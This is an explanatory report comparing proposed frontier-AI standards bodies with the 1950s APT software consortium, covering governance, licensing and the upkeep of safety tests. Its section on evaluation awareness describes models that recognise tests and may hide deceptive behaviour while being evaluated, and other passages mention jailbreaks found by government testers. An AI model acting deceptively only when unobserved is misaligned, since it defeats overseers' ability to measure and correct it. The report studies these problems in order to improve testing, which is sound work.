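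AI developers have discussed an organisation that would judge its members' products. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models before release.

His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA makes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

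Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Its developer would voluntarily share it for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that affected national security. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the review before its developer could release it in the United States.

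Hassabis wanted the body to consult developers about the tests at first, then build the expertise to write its own held-out tests, which developers could not train their models to pass. He suggested updating the tests about every three months. The industry would provide most of the money, which would have to cover computing power and salaries high enough to attract leading experts. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

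In the essay, Hassabis asked for a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with an independent majority. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

Developers had a reason to want such a body. In June 2026 the Trump administration suddenly froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A standards body with known tests and a 30-day limit would make a release easier to plan.

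Other company leaders agreed that frontier models needed outside scrutiny, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the FINRA model was still growing a week after Hassabis's essay. On 23 July three policy experts warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that how well such a regulator worked would depend on design choices people were then making.

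### SAFA leaves out the government

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body among themselves. The talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

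On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies planned to set up SAFA without government oversight. The details come from people who spoke to The Information anonymously, and later articles mostly repeat them. OpenAI confirmed in a statement that the companies were working together, but not how SAFA would operate.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李 [Li]), a Chinese account of The Information's article, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government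 became more involved.

According to Li, the plan gave SAFA four main functions:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run safety tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models. They wanted to add to CAISI's tests but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA only certified auditors, it would still need somebody to write the tests the auditors used.

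Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determined which models needed assessment, and the planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. Some in the industry worried this would let the founders make rules that kept competitors out. Stan adds that the companies had not defined SAFA's enforcement powers, so it was unclear what would happen if a member ignored a standard or released a model that had failed a test.

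The working group considered well-known outsiders for the leading positions, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, but it had not yet approached all of them. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to another Chinese report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI. He knew the subject well but had ties to both a company that SAFA would judge and the government body whose work SAFA might duplicate.

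As of early December 2026, SAFA is not known to have launched or published any rules. After signing the White House accord, its founders made another voluntary commitment in December, when they joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in agreeing to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes these as ten principles for responsible development, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III met the companies in Scotland.

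The planned body differs from the APT Project mainly in what it would judge:

| Question | APT Project, 1959 | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | AIA member companies | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Leaders not yet chosen, with no government oversight |
| What do members give? | At least one full-time programmer each | Most of the money, and early access to their models | Unknown |
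| What does the body judge? | Members' contributions to APT | Members' models | Members' models and safety practices |
| What can happen to a member that falls short? | It loses its place in the project | Eventually, it cannot release the model in the United States | Not settled |

### Should developers judge themselves?

Critics of self-regulation think companies in a race cannot be trusted to restrain themselves. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded to the White House accord by calling for legal liability, regulation and changes to the competition that drives unsafe decisions. Duball quotes him in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as saying the American people bear the consequences of those decisions. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists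 Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised another doubt. According to Li, this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which might not solve the underlying problem. This criticism has some weight because SAFA's three founders had also helped to start the Forum, with similar aims, and the Forum still has no public test suite.

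The companies' defenders argue that the companies have both the knowledge and the motive to police themselves. Trump told reporters that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also expected the companies to police each other because their own businesses would be "at stake" if something went wrong. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said the companies might do more later.

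Londono (2026) took a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The argument from complexity is the weaker of the two, because outsiders can test frontier models if they have access. Britain's AI Security Institute and SecureBio have done so, and neither belongs to a developer. Developers still know their models best, which is a good reason to ask for their help in writing tests.

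The companies' motive is real, since a serious accident could ruin a developer, but it may be too weak when a release is close. According to The New York Times, as cited by Duball, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and the company ignored them. Executives had also called for faster testing. If a company's own staff cannot slow it down, a committee of its competitors might, but only if the company has agreed in advance to accept the committee's decision.

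Competitors would also have their own interests. Suppose three developers test their new models on the same hundred hacking tasks, and the models solve 40, 55 and 70. The developers then vote on the score above which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. The two with the weaker models could choose 60, which would delay only their strongest rival. Or all three could agree on 75, which would delay nobody. In both cases they would have chosen the limit for commercial reasons, without asking how many solved tasks make a model dangerous.

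FINRA's members face this problem, which did not arise for the aircraft makers when the Coordinator arbitrated between two versions of a program. But the law gives FINRA advantages that SAFA would lack. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Public members outnumber industry members on its board. FINRA is therefore a good precedent for Hassabis's July proposal, but a poor one for a body without government oversight.

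### Which of APT's rules would still work?

AI developers could easily copy APT's rule on contributions. If SAFA's three founders each lent one full-time person who spent half their time on new work, as in APT, together they would produce only one and a half person-years of new work a year. To match the seven person-years from APT's fourteen plants, each founder would have to lend nearly five people, which is few for companies of their size. Lending staff also has an advantage over paying a fee, because the people who best understand a model's abilities work for its developer.

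APT set aside a quarter of each programmer's time for liaison, so that they could tell colleagues at their own company everything about the system. This would be just as useful for a shared evaluation harness, but anyone who helped write held-out test items would have to keep them secret from their employer. Developers could therefore share the work on the harness freely, while the people who wrote test items moved to an independent organisation and stayed away from model training until those items were out of use.

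"Mutually agreeable" assignments would also work better for the harness than for the test items, because a developer could avoid working on items about the dangers its own model was most likely to pose. The body running the test would have to decide which dangers to cover before it asked for volunteers.

A neutral coordinator would be even more valuable to AI developers than it was to the aircraft makers. MLCommons already plays a role like MIT's for AILuminate, as Meridian Labs does for Petri. APT later had a coordinator from one of the member companies. That arrangement would be much harder to defend if the coordinator's rulings could delay a competitor's model.

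Giving safety testers the liability protection that APT gave its Coordinator would also require more care. A company that used APT accepted the risk of errors when it joined, but if a safety body wrongly passed a model, the harm might fall on people who never agreed to its rules. Complete protection would give the body little reason to be careful, while no protection might discourage good testers from working for it. A law could protect testers who followed a published procedure and leave developers responsible for what their models did.

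Expulsion would be the least useful of APT's rules for SAFA to copy. A company that left the APT Project lost help with its own work, so it had a reason to meet its obligations. A developer expelled from SAFA would be free of SAFA's tests. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with developers outside SAFA, and the September plan had no such commitment from any of them.

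## Who owned the shared work, and who could use it?

No known agreement settled who owned APT. The 1959 rules covered who could get the programs, what they paid and how programmers received credit, but not who held the rights to a routine that, say, Lockheed had written for everyone. The companies could manage without such a rule partly because the shared programs contained little that any of them wanted to keep secret. The software that runs AI safety tests also contains little that developers want to keep secret, but much of the other material that goes into the tests does.

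### Programs for members, manuals for outsiders

Under the APT Project Directive, the AIA supplied participating companies with all the project's programs and documentation at cost. It promised other companies only revisions to the documentation, also at cost, though they could get single copies of the original manuals too. Each participant received ten ordinary copies across the six volumes, plus a master of each volume from which it could print as many more as it liked.

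An outsider with enough programmers could still, in principle, have written its own version from the manuals, because the fourth volume described each program in detail, with flow diagrams and notes on the coding. But the members had needed 21 months to write theirs, and joining the project to get the punched cards was much cheaper. The AIA could also send cards to "authorized organizations", a term the Directive left undefined, so there may have been exceptions. The prices are unknown because the AIA had not yet worked out its charges when Ross finished the manual.

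MIT had shared its earlier work more freely. According to *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976), MIT gave its research results on numerically controlled machine tools to all interested companies for free in 1953. It had finished that research by then. APT still needed programmers, and reserving the cards for participants gave companies a reason to provide programmers.

The Aerospace Industries Association nevertheless called the project "public service of a high order" in its 1961 annual report. Outsiders could learn the language from *A description of the APT language*, published in a computing journal in 1963. The paper set out the language's rules in the formal notation used for ALGOL 60, another programming language, but did not give readers the program that carried out those rules.

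### Patents, copyright and credit

The manual opens with a standard government notice that having the government's drawings or data gave no one permission to "manufacture, use or sell any patented invention" related to them. The notice does not show that anyone had patented part of APT, but John Parsons and his colleague Frank Stulen received a patent on numerical control in January 1958. Bendix, which made Northrop's controllers, took an exclusive licence. A company could therefore have a full set of APT manuals and still need permission to build a controller.

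Copyright law gave the companies little guidance. In 1959 the US Copyright Office had not yet registered any computer program. North American Aviation, Dale Smith's employer, submitted the first one on magnetic tape in November 1961. The Office registered it in June 1964, a month after it registered two short programs by a law student. Congress did not define computer programs in the copyright statute until 1980.

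Under the law in 1959, an owner who published a work without a copyright notice generally lost the copyright. The manual's opening pages have no notice. A court might have decided that sending cards to a limited group of companies did not count as publication, but no case about APT is known.

The project was more careful about credit. Each volume listed its authors, and anyone who changed a page was supposed to type their initials and the date at the bottom. Ross's example is "O.D.S. 6/26/59", evidently for O. Dale Smith. These records gave programmers some recognition and helped readers see whom to ask about a change, but gave neither the programmer nor the employer any stated right over the code.

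The Directive also left open whether a company that withdrew could stop the others from using its routines. In practice it would have had little chance of stopping them, since every plant already had the cards. Later changes in the project's management are not known to have settled the matter. According to Miller (1969), in *GE Time-Sharing Service Makes News*, the IIT Research Institute in Chicago was coordinating APT by 1969 with support from companies both inside and outside the AIA. More companies therefore had an interest in the code, but this arrangement does not show who owned it.

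### The aircraft makers already shared patents

The industry had much clearer rules for aircraft inventions. Since 1917, the manufacturers had pooled their patents through a separate body, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) traces the pool to a dispute between the Wright brothers and Glenn Curtiss over how to keep an aeroplane level. The Wrights' successor company demanded $1,000 for each aircraft that other firms built. When the United States entered the First World War, the government wanted aircraft quickly, and Congress passed legislation that would have allowed the government to take over the patents. The company then settled for $135 per aircraft, up to a total of $2 million.

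Members licensed their aircraft patents to one another, including any they acquired later, and could use most of them without paying. A member who thought an invention deserved payment could take it to a board of three arbitrators, which set the royalty. The pool contained 750 patents in 1935, and since 1929 members had taken 159 of them to arbitration. The board refused payment for 87, awarded it for 51, and apparently had not decided the rest. If a company left the pool, the patents it had already contributed stayed in.

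The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1972) against the pool names as defendants all nine aircraft makers on Ross's 1959 list of contributors, or their successors or parent companies. It lists Convair under its parent, General Dynamics, and Chance Vought under Ling-Temco-Vought. Some of the nine may not have belonged to the pool in 1957, since companies joined at different dates.

The patent pool probably did not cover APT. It applied to patents on inventions that could be used in or in connection with aeroplanes, and APT was a program for cutting metal parts of any kind. IBM and MIT, which also wrote parts of APT, were not among the defendants. But manufacturers that already licensed their wing and fuselage patents to competitors had less reason to keep to themselves a routine for calculating where two surfaces met.

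The Department of Justice (1972) later accused the pool's members of violating antitrust law by eliminating competition in research, since a company had less to gain from an invention that its rivals could also use. It also objected to a rule that stopped a member from buying patent rights on terms that shut the others out. The members gave up the pool in a 1975 settlement. Bittlingmayer doubts that reducing competition was the pool's main effect, and argues that such a pool can spare companies costly disputes over who invented what.

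AI developers would be safer copying APT's narrower arrangement. An APT member shared the work it did for the project and remained free to develop or buy anything else for itself. A pool of every present and future invention for testing AI models would invite the objection that the Justice Department raised in 1972.

### Shared geometry, private parts

Companies could tolerate APT's loose terms because the shared programs did not need to contain the shapes of any company's parts. This followed from one of the original design requirements that Ross listed in 1978, independence from particular types of surface. The dimensions of a part were in the part program, which each company wrote for itself and did not have to share. In the rocker arm example, the user supplied two circles and APT supplied the method for finding where they crossed.

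Much of the knowledge of machining also stayed in the plants. The part programmer decided the order of the cuts, using knowledge of tools and metals that APT did not contain. Plant staff also chose the cutter and the spindle speed and designed the fixtures that held the metal in place. Two companies with identical cards could therefore still differ greatly in how fast and cheaply they made a part.

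A company could also keep some of its programming private. The manual's sixth volume explained how users could add words to the language and new types of surface to the system. Members had to carry out the assignments they accepted, but no rule required them to hand over every addition they made for their own use.

Companies inevitably revealed some information to each other. A company that proposed work on an unusual kind of surface gave its competitors a hint about the shapes it expected to cut. But it did not have to reveal the wing it had in mind, and it seldom had a reason to send anyone a real part program, because the Coordinator was not obliged to find faults in part programs.

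### Open licences for test software

An evaluation harness is just as easy to share without revealing its users' secrets, because each developer keeps its own model and whoever wrote the test items can keep them.

The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect under the MIT licence, and Anthropic released Petri under the same licence. Anyone may use, copy, change or sell the software without paying, provided that copies keep the copyright and licence notice. The software comes without a warranty, and the developers accept no liability for faults.

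MLCommons uses the Apache licence for the software that runs AILuminate. Unlike the MIT licence, it explicitly covers patents. Each contributor gives every user a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licences that came with the software. This achieves part of what the aircraft makers' pool did, but it covers only that software and is open to everybody.

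Unlike APT, modern projects also have rules for contributed code. Inspect's code is on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and under GitHub's terms contributions normally come under the project's own licence. A company that adds a component can keep its copyright but cannot later withdraw the permission it has given to users who follow the licence.

The drawback of Inspect's open licence is that nobody has to contribute. A developer can take Inspect, improve it privately and give nothing back, whereas a company that wanted APT's cards generally had to assign a programmer to the project. AI developers could adopt a similar rule, but it would shut out universities and small testing organisations, which are the most likely to check a developer's results independently. The open licence is therefore probably better for safety tests, even if somebody else has to pay for the upkeep.

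### What developers hold back

A good test question about making a weapon, together with its marking guide, may teach a reader something about how to make one. Nemesys Insights held back its prompts on bacteria for this reason.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, found a way to share part of such knowledge in 2025. They were building a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics such as nuclear power. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that the company's technical staff could see it, and kept its more sensitive knowledge to itself. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing the classifier.

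Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests and said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. The same division of work would suit a shared safety test. But outsiders who cannot see the list or the conversations have to take the 96 per cent figure on trust. They can't tell whether the remaining 4 per cent were trivial mistakes or involved the most dangerous requests.

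Developers also guard their methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The same methods can improve a commercial product, and those that bypass safeguards can help an attacker. But a tester who lacks them may underestimate a model. In April 2025 METR warned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 only briefly, with simple supporting software, and that the model would probably have performed better if METR had put more effort into the tests.

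Anthropic has given government testers more help. In September 2025 it said it had let CAISI and the AI Security Institute test versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and had given them internal documents about its safeguards and known weaknesses. The testers found serious flaws, including a jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its defences. The public learned what kinds of attack had worked, but not enough to repeat them. Withholding the details is sensible while a weakness remains open, but it prevents another developer from checking its own model for the same flaw unless somebody shares them privately.

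Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access to unreleased models. A competitor could learn a great deal from a few days with a new model, so developers usually require outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements. The testers send prompts to the developer's computers and never receive a copy of the model. For example, other researchers can test the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI released, but they cannot repeat SecureBio's most important finding unless OpenAI gives them access to the early variant that rarely refused requests. By contrast, an aircraft maker that doubted a competitor's report of a fault in APT could run the same cards itself.

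Test results may be the hardest thing to share, because a bad one can delay a release or drive away customers. Much depends on who controls what a tester publishes. In November 2025 OpenAI said that its outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews their planned publications for confidential material and factual accuracy.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 shows what such a review can involve. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it was trained, which helped METR judge whether its tests were missing something. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that it had not applied to the other reports on its website. The arrangement probably improved the evaluation, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI removed anything important.

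Testers need no such permission for a model that anyone can download. CAISI ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers and published an unflattering evaluation of them in September 2025. DeepSeek could dispute the findings but not block their publication. Readers had reason for some caution, since CAISI is a US government agency that was comparing Chinese models with American ones, and it did not publish some of the tests it used.

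The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a compromise for models already on the market. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done, agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against those who act responsibly. A company can ask for time to deal with a problem before the findings are published, but normally no more than 30 business days after it learns of them. It may ask for longer only in exceptional cases where publication would make a serious risk materially worse.

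A similar limit would be even more useful before release, when a bad result can still change the developer's plans. The developer and the tester would have to agree on it before testing, because a developer that has already seen a damaging result has little reason to accept a deadline for publishing it.

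## Who kept APT working, and what would keep a shared test suite valid?

In the 1959 manual, Ross expected APT's programs to be in a "continual state of flux". The companies were adding new kinds of surface, cutter and machine tool while still correcting faults in the first version. The documentation was already behind the programs when MIT printed it, and Ross conceded that much of it was obsolete.

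### Card decks, change memos and numbered pages

The Coordinator kept the master decks of punched cards for APT. After approving a change, the Coordinator sent the new or corrected cards and a "change memo" announcing the change to an agency chosen by the AIA. The agency copied both and mailed them to the companies, and the programmer at each plant updated that plant's deck. A plant that ignored the memos would gradually end up with a different version of APT from everyone else.

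Ross designed the manual so that programmers could change it without reprinting it. Two pages added after page 6-5 became 6-5.1 and 6-5.2, and a page later added between those two became 6-5.1.1, so the rest of the chapter kept its numbers. Ross generally preferred to insert new material where it belonged, even if that meant changing all six volumes, because newcomers would always be reading from the beginning. He warned that without complete documentation the project would eventually become "chaotic", since anyone who wanted to change a program would have to find the person who wrote it.

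APT improved with use. Programmers were already working on better methods for the shapes that the central calculation could not handle. Ross also expected the error messages to become more helpful as people learned what usually went wrong. It was useful to have many plants involved because he wanted every user to benefit from their combined experience.

### From volunteers to a paid programme

The job of coordinating APT changed hands quickly. In June 1958, MIT handed it to a group led by Dale Smith of North American. In a 1959 paper excerpted by hopl.info, Ross named McDonnell Aircraft of St Louis as the coordinator. Each new coordinator had to take over the master decks and learn enough about the programs to judge proposed changes.

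In the early 1960s the AIA moved the work to a research contractor in Chicago, the Armour Research Foundation, which became the IIT Research Institute in 1963. Carter (1986), in *CAM-I*, reports that the institute handled the administration and technical work of what became the APT Long Range Program, with support from many large corporations in the United States and Europe. No known record gives the programme's fees or staff size.

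The limits of volunteer labour probably explain much of the change. Members could decline assignments, and repairs are less attractive than new features. Employers could also move their programmers to other jobs, and the project would then lose what they knew. The companies had written APT for the IBM 704, which IBM was already replacing. Each new model required a large conversion that all the members needed but none had much reason to do alone. A paid programme also suited companies that wanted to use APT but could not spare a programmer.

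In a 1971 comparison for NASA, Aranda, Brandin and colleagues ran 150 part programs through three versions of APT: the Chicago programme's APT IV, IBM's NC/360, and APT/70 from their own employer, Symbolic Control. Their ranking of the three may therefore be biased, but their account of where each version came from is useful for understanding how the programme fared.

The Chicago programme designed APT IV in 1964, had a version running on an IBM 7094 in 1967, and released an experimental version for IBM's newer System/360 in 1968. In January 1971, APT IV was still experimental, and about half of the programme's members were using NC/360, which IBM had adapted from an earlier Chicago release, APT III. IBM repaired its version often, and issued 43 updates after the release that Aranda and colleagues tested.

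Symbolic Control had also built on the shared work, rewriting nearly all of APT but keeping the central path calculation from a later release of APT III. Aranda and colleagues considered that release the most reliable version the programme had produced. Paying a central staff had given APT a permanent home and at least one very good release, but had not kept the members on a single version.

Such a split would harm a shared safety test more than it harmed APT, because the scores of developers who ran their own repaired copies would no longer be comparable.

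Carter traces the history of Computer Aided Manufacturing-International (CAM-I) back to the Chicago programme. UIA's *Consortium for Advanced Management* describes CAM-I as a member-owned non-profit corporation and dates it to 1972. Computer makers continued to support APT for their own customers. For example, Control Data issued a revised *Automatically Programmed Tooling System (APT IV) Version 2 Reference Manual* in December 1979. CAM-I later moved away from machine tools altogether. Its *Annual Report to Members 2011* describes a consortium concerned with how organisations manage costs, processes and performance.

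### Why test items wear out

The 150 part programs in the NASA comparison were a kind of test suite, drawn from 17 sources that included the Chicago programme's own standard tests. Aranda and colleagues wrote that people had traditionally tested APT this way, by running a given set of part programs and comparing the results with those of other versions.

Such a set could last for years. If APT failed on one of the parts and a programmer corrected the fault, the new version really could make that part, and the same part program would reveal the fault if a later change brought it back.

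An AI test item is a sample from a much wider range of tasks. Whether a model can break into one particular practice computer matters only as evidence of what it could do to other computers, and a memorised answer doesn't provide that evidence.

The software that runs the tests ages more like APT. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists a fix, released on 31 October, for a fault that could stop a test when Inspect did not recognise a new Claude model and the model's available tools changed. Someone has to encounter such a fault before anyone can fix it, so test software with many users should become more reliable. But the test items become less reliable with use, for three main reasons.

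### Contamination

Developers train their models on large amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web. If people discuss a test online or publish its answers, some of that material is likely to end up in the training data, especially if the test is popular, because more copies will exist.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source software projects for models to repair. They gave models a description of each fault, but not the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right 76 per cent of the time. For projects outside the benchmark, no model did better than 53 per cent.

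The gap suggests, but does not prove, that the models had memorised part of the benchmark. The benchmark uses well-known projects, so the models might have learned those projects' files from other sources. Either way, a high score on those 500 problems would overstate how well a model could repair unfamiliar software.

Suppose a model can really solve 60 per cent of a type of task, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test items. It passes all of that fifth and 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 per cent.

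In a test of dangerous ability, this error might lead the developer to add safeguards that the model does not need. It is more serious in a test of refusals, because a model that has learned to refuse a thousand familiar requests looks safe but may still answer them when they are reworded.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Benchmarks with secret test data were no less likely to be saturated than public ones. Secrecy can prevent contamination, but models can still become good enough to solve the items without having seen them.

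Safety tests saturate too. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost every task Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. The test had been useful for showing what models could not yet do, but once a model solves every task, its developer must either find a harder test or assume that the model has the dangerous ability.

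Saturation also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and model A passes 97 per cent of them while model B passes 98 per cent. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) is:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) = √0.0000487 ≈ 0.0070

The scores differ by 0.01, which is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference significant. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15 per cent of the time. With the same pass rates, the test would need nearly 1,900 items for the difference to count as significant.

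Harder items would distinguish the models better than more items would. Model A passes about 32 items for each one it fails, and model B passes 49, so B's odds of passing are about 1.5 times A's. If that ratio held on a test so hard that A passed only half the items, B would pass about 60 per cent. With 1,000 items, that difference would be 4.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

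The calculation for the easy test is too pessimistic if both models tend to fail the same items. In the extreme case, all 20 of B's failures are among A's 30. The models then differ on ten items, and B passes all ten, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. Testers should therefore compare the results item by item before giving up on a test.

Mistakes in the marking guide have the opposite effect. If the guide gives the wrong answer for 15 of the 1,000 items, and both models answer them correctly, those items account for half of A's recorded failures and three-quarters of B's. When models score near the top of the scale, 15 bad items can hide most of what the tester is trying to measure, though they would hardly matter in a test that most models failed.

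### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the researchers recommended that future test procedures measure evaluation awareness separately.

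Newer models appear to notice tests more often. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased in many settings while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable. It also acknowledged that awareness of being tested had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives figures from a study done with OpenAI. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. Some of the training meant to improve models' behaviour also at least doubled that rate. Better test results are therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be behaving better in general or may only have learned to recognise when it is being tested.

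Suppose a model would act deceptively in 10 per cent of real situations like those in a test, but never does so when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 2 per cent of the test items, the measured rate of deception is 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent, and if it recognises 80 per cent, to 2 per cent. If two developers ran the same test on equally deceptive models, the one whose model was better at recognising tests would get the better result. These figures assume the worst case, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

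Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but this probably undercounts it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post that reviews the evidence, reports that Anthropic's Mythos showed signs of recognising tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

Keeping test items secret offers little protection here, because a model can recognise a type of situation that it has never seen before. Testers can make the situation more realistic, as Petri's Dish add-on tries to do, or study how models behave in actual use. A shared test of behaviour would therefore need more help from each developer than a shared test of knowledge.

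### Replacing and retiring items

Withholding test items, as AILuminate does, delays contamination, but somebody eventually has to write new ones. Every official test sends the items to a developer's computers, and the developer has to be trusted not to keep them.

White, Dooley and colleagues planned for this in *LiveBench* (2025), a general benchmark with questions drawn from recent sources. They intended to replace all the questions about every six months. Hassabis's proposed standards body would update its tests about every three months.

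New test questions are expensive. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert knowledge. The final version has 2,500 questions, which works out to $200 each, not counting the cost of review. At that price, replacing a 1,000-question test every three months would cost $800,000 a year. Questions about biological weapons or hacking would probably cost more, because fewer people are qualified to write them and the maintainer would have to check their identities.

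Replacing test items also makes progress harder to track. If a developer tests one model on the March items and its successor on the June items, the successor may score higher only because the June items were easier. The maintainer can reduce this problem by keeping some items in both sets, or by running the older model on the new set if the developer still makes it available.

Even a small repair to a test can make old scores misleading. Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests for the Inspect harness, sets out a system for warning users about this in its *Task Versioning*. Each test has a version such as 2-A. The number goes up when a change to the items, prompt or scoring could make new results incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to alter how they run the test. The plants learned from APT's change memos what had changed in their cards. A correction to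 APT did not alter a wing rib that a plant had already cut and measured, but when a maintainer corrects the scoring of an AI test, every earlier score may need recalculating.

Some tests are beyond repair. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in about 59 per cent of them, which is at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The faults included tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes, evidently because they had seen them in training.

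OpenAI gave its reasons publicly, and the faults it found would have affected other developers too. But a developer could also drop a test that its newest model had failed, so a shared suite would need a rule for withdrawing tests, agreed in advance. For instance, an independent maintainer could stop using a test on frontier models once the three best had passed 95 per cent of it and a harder test was ready. The old test could still be useful for smaller models below that score.

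### What happened to Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals has an unusually clear public record of what upkeep involves. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that it had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and that volunteers from many organisations were adding more. Britain's AI Security Institute paid the non-profit Arcadia Impact to manage it.

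In September 2025 Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 to keep the project going. According to its funding bid, *Inspect Evals*, it had asked the institute for enough money to raise its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to three, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut the number to 1.2. The project expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within its target times, usually three days or less.

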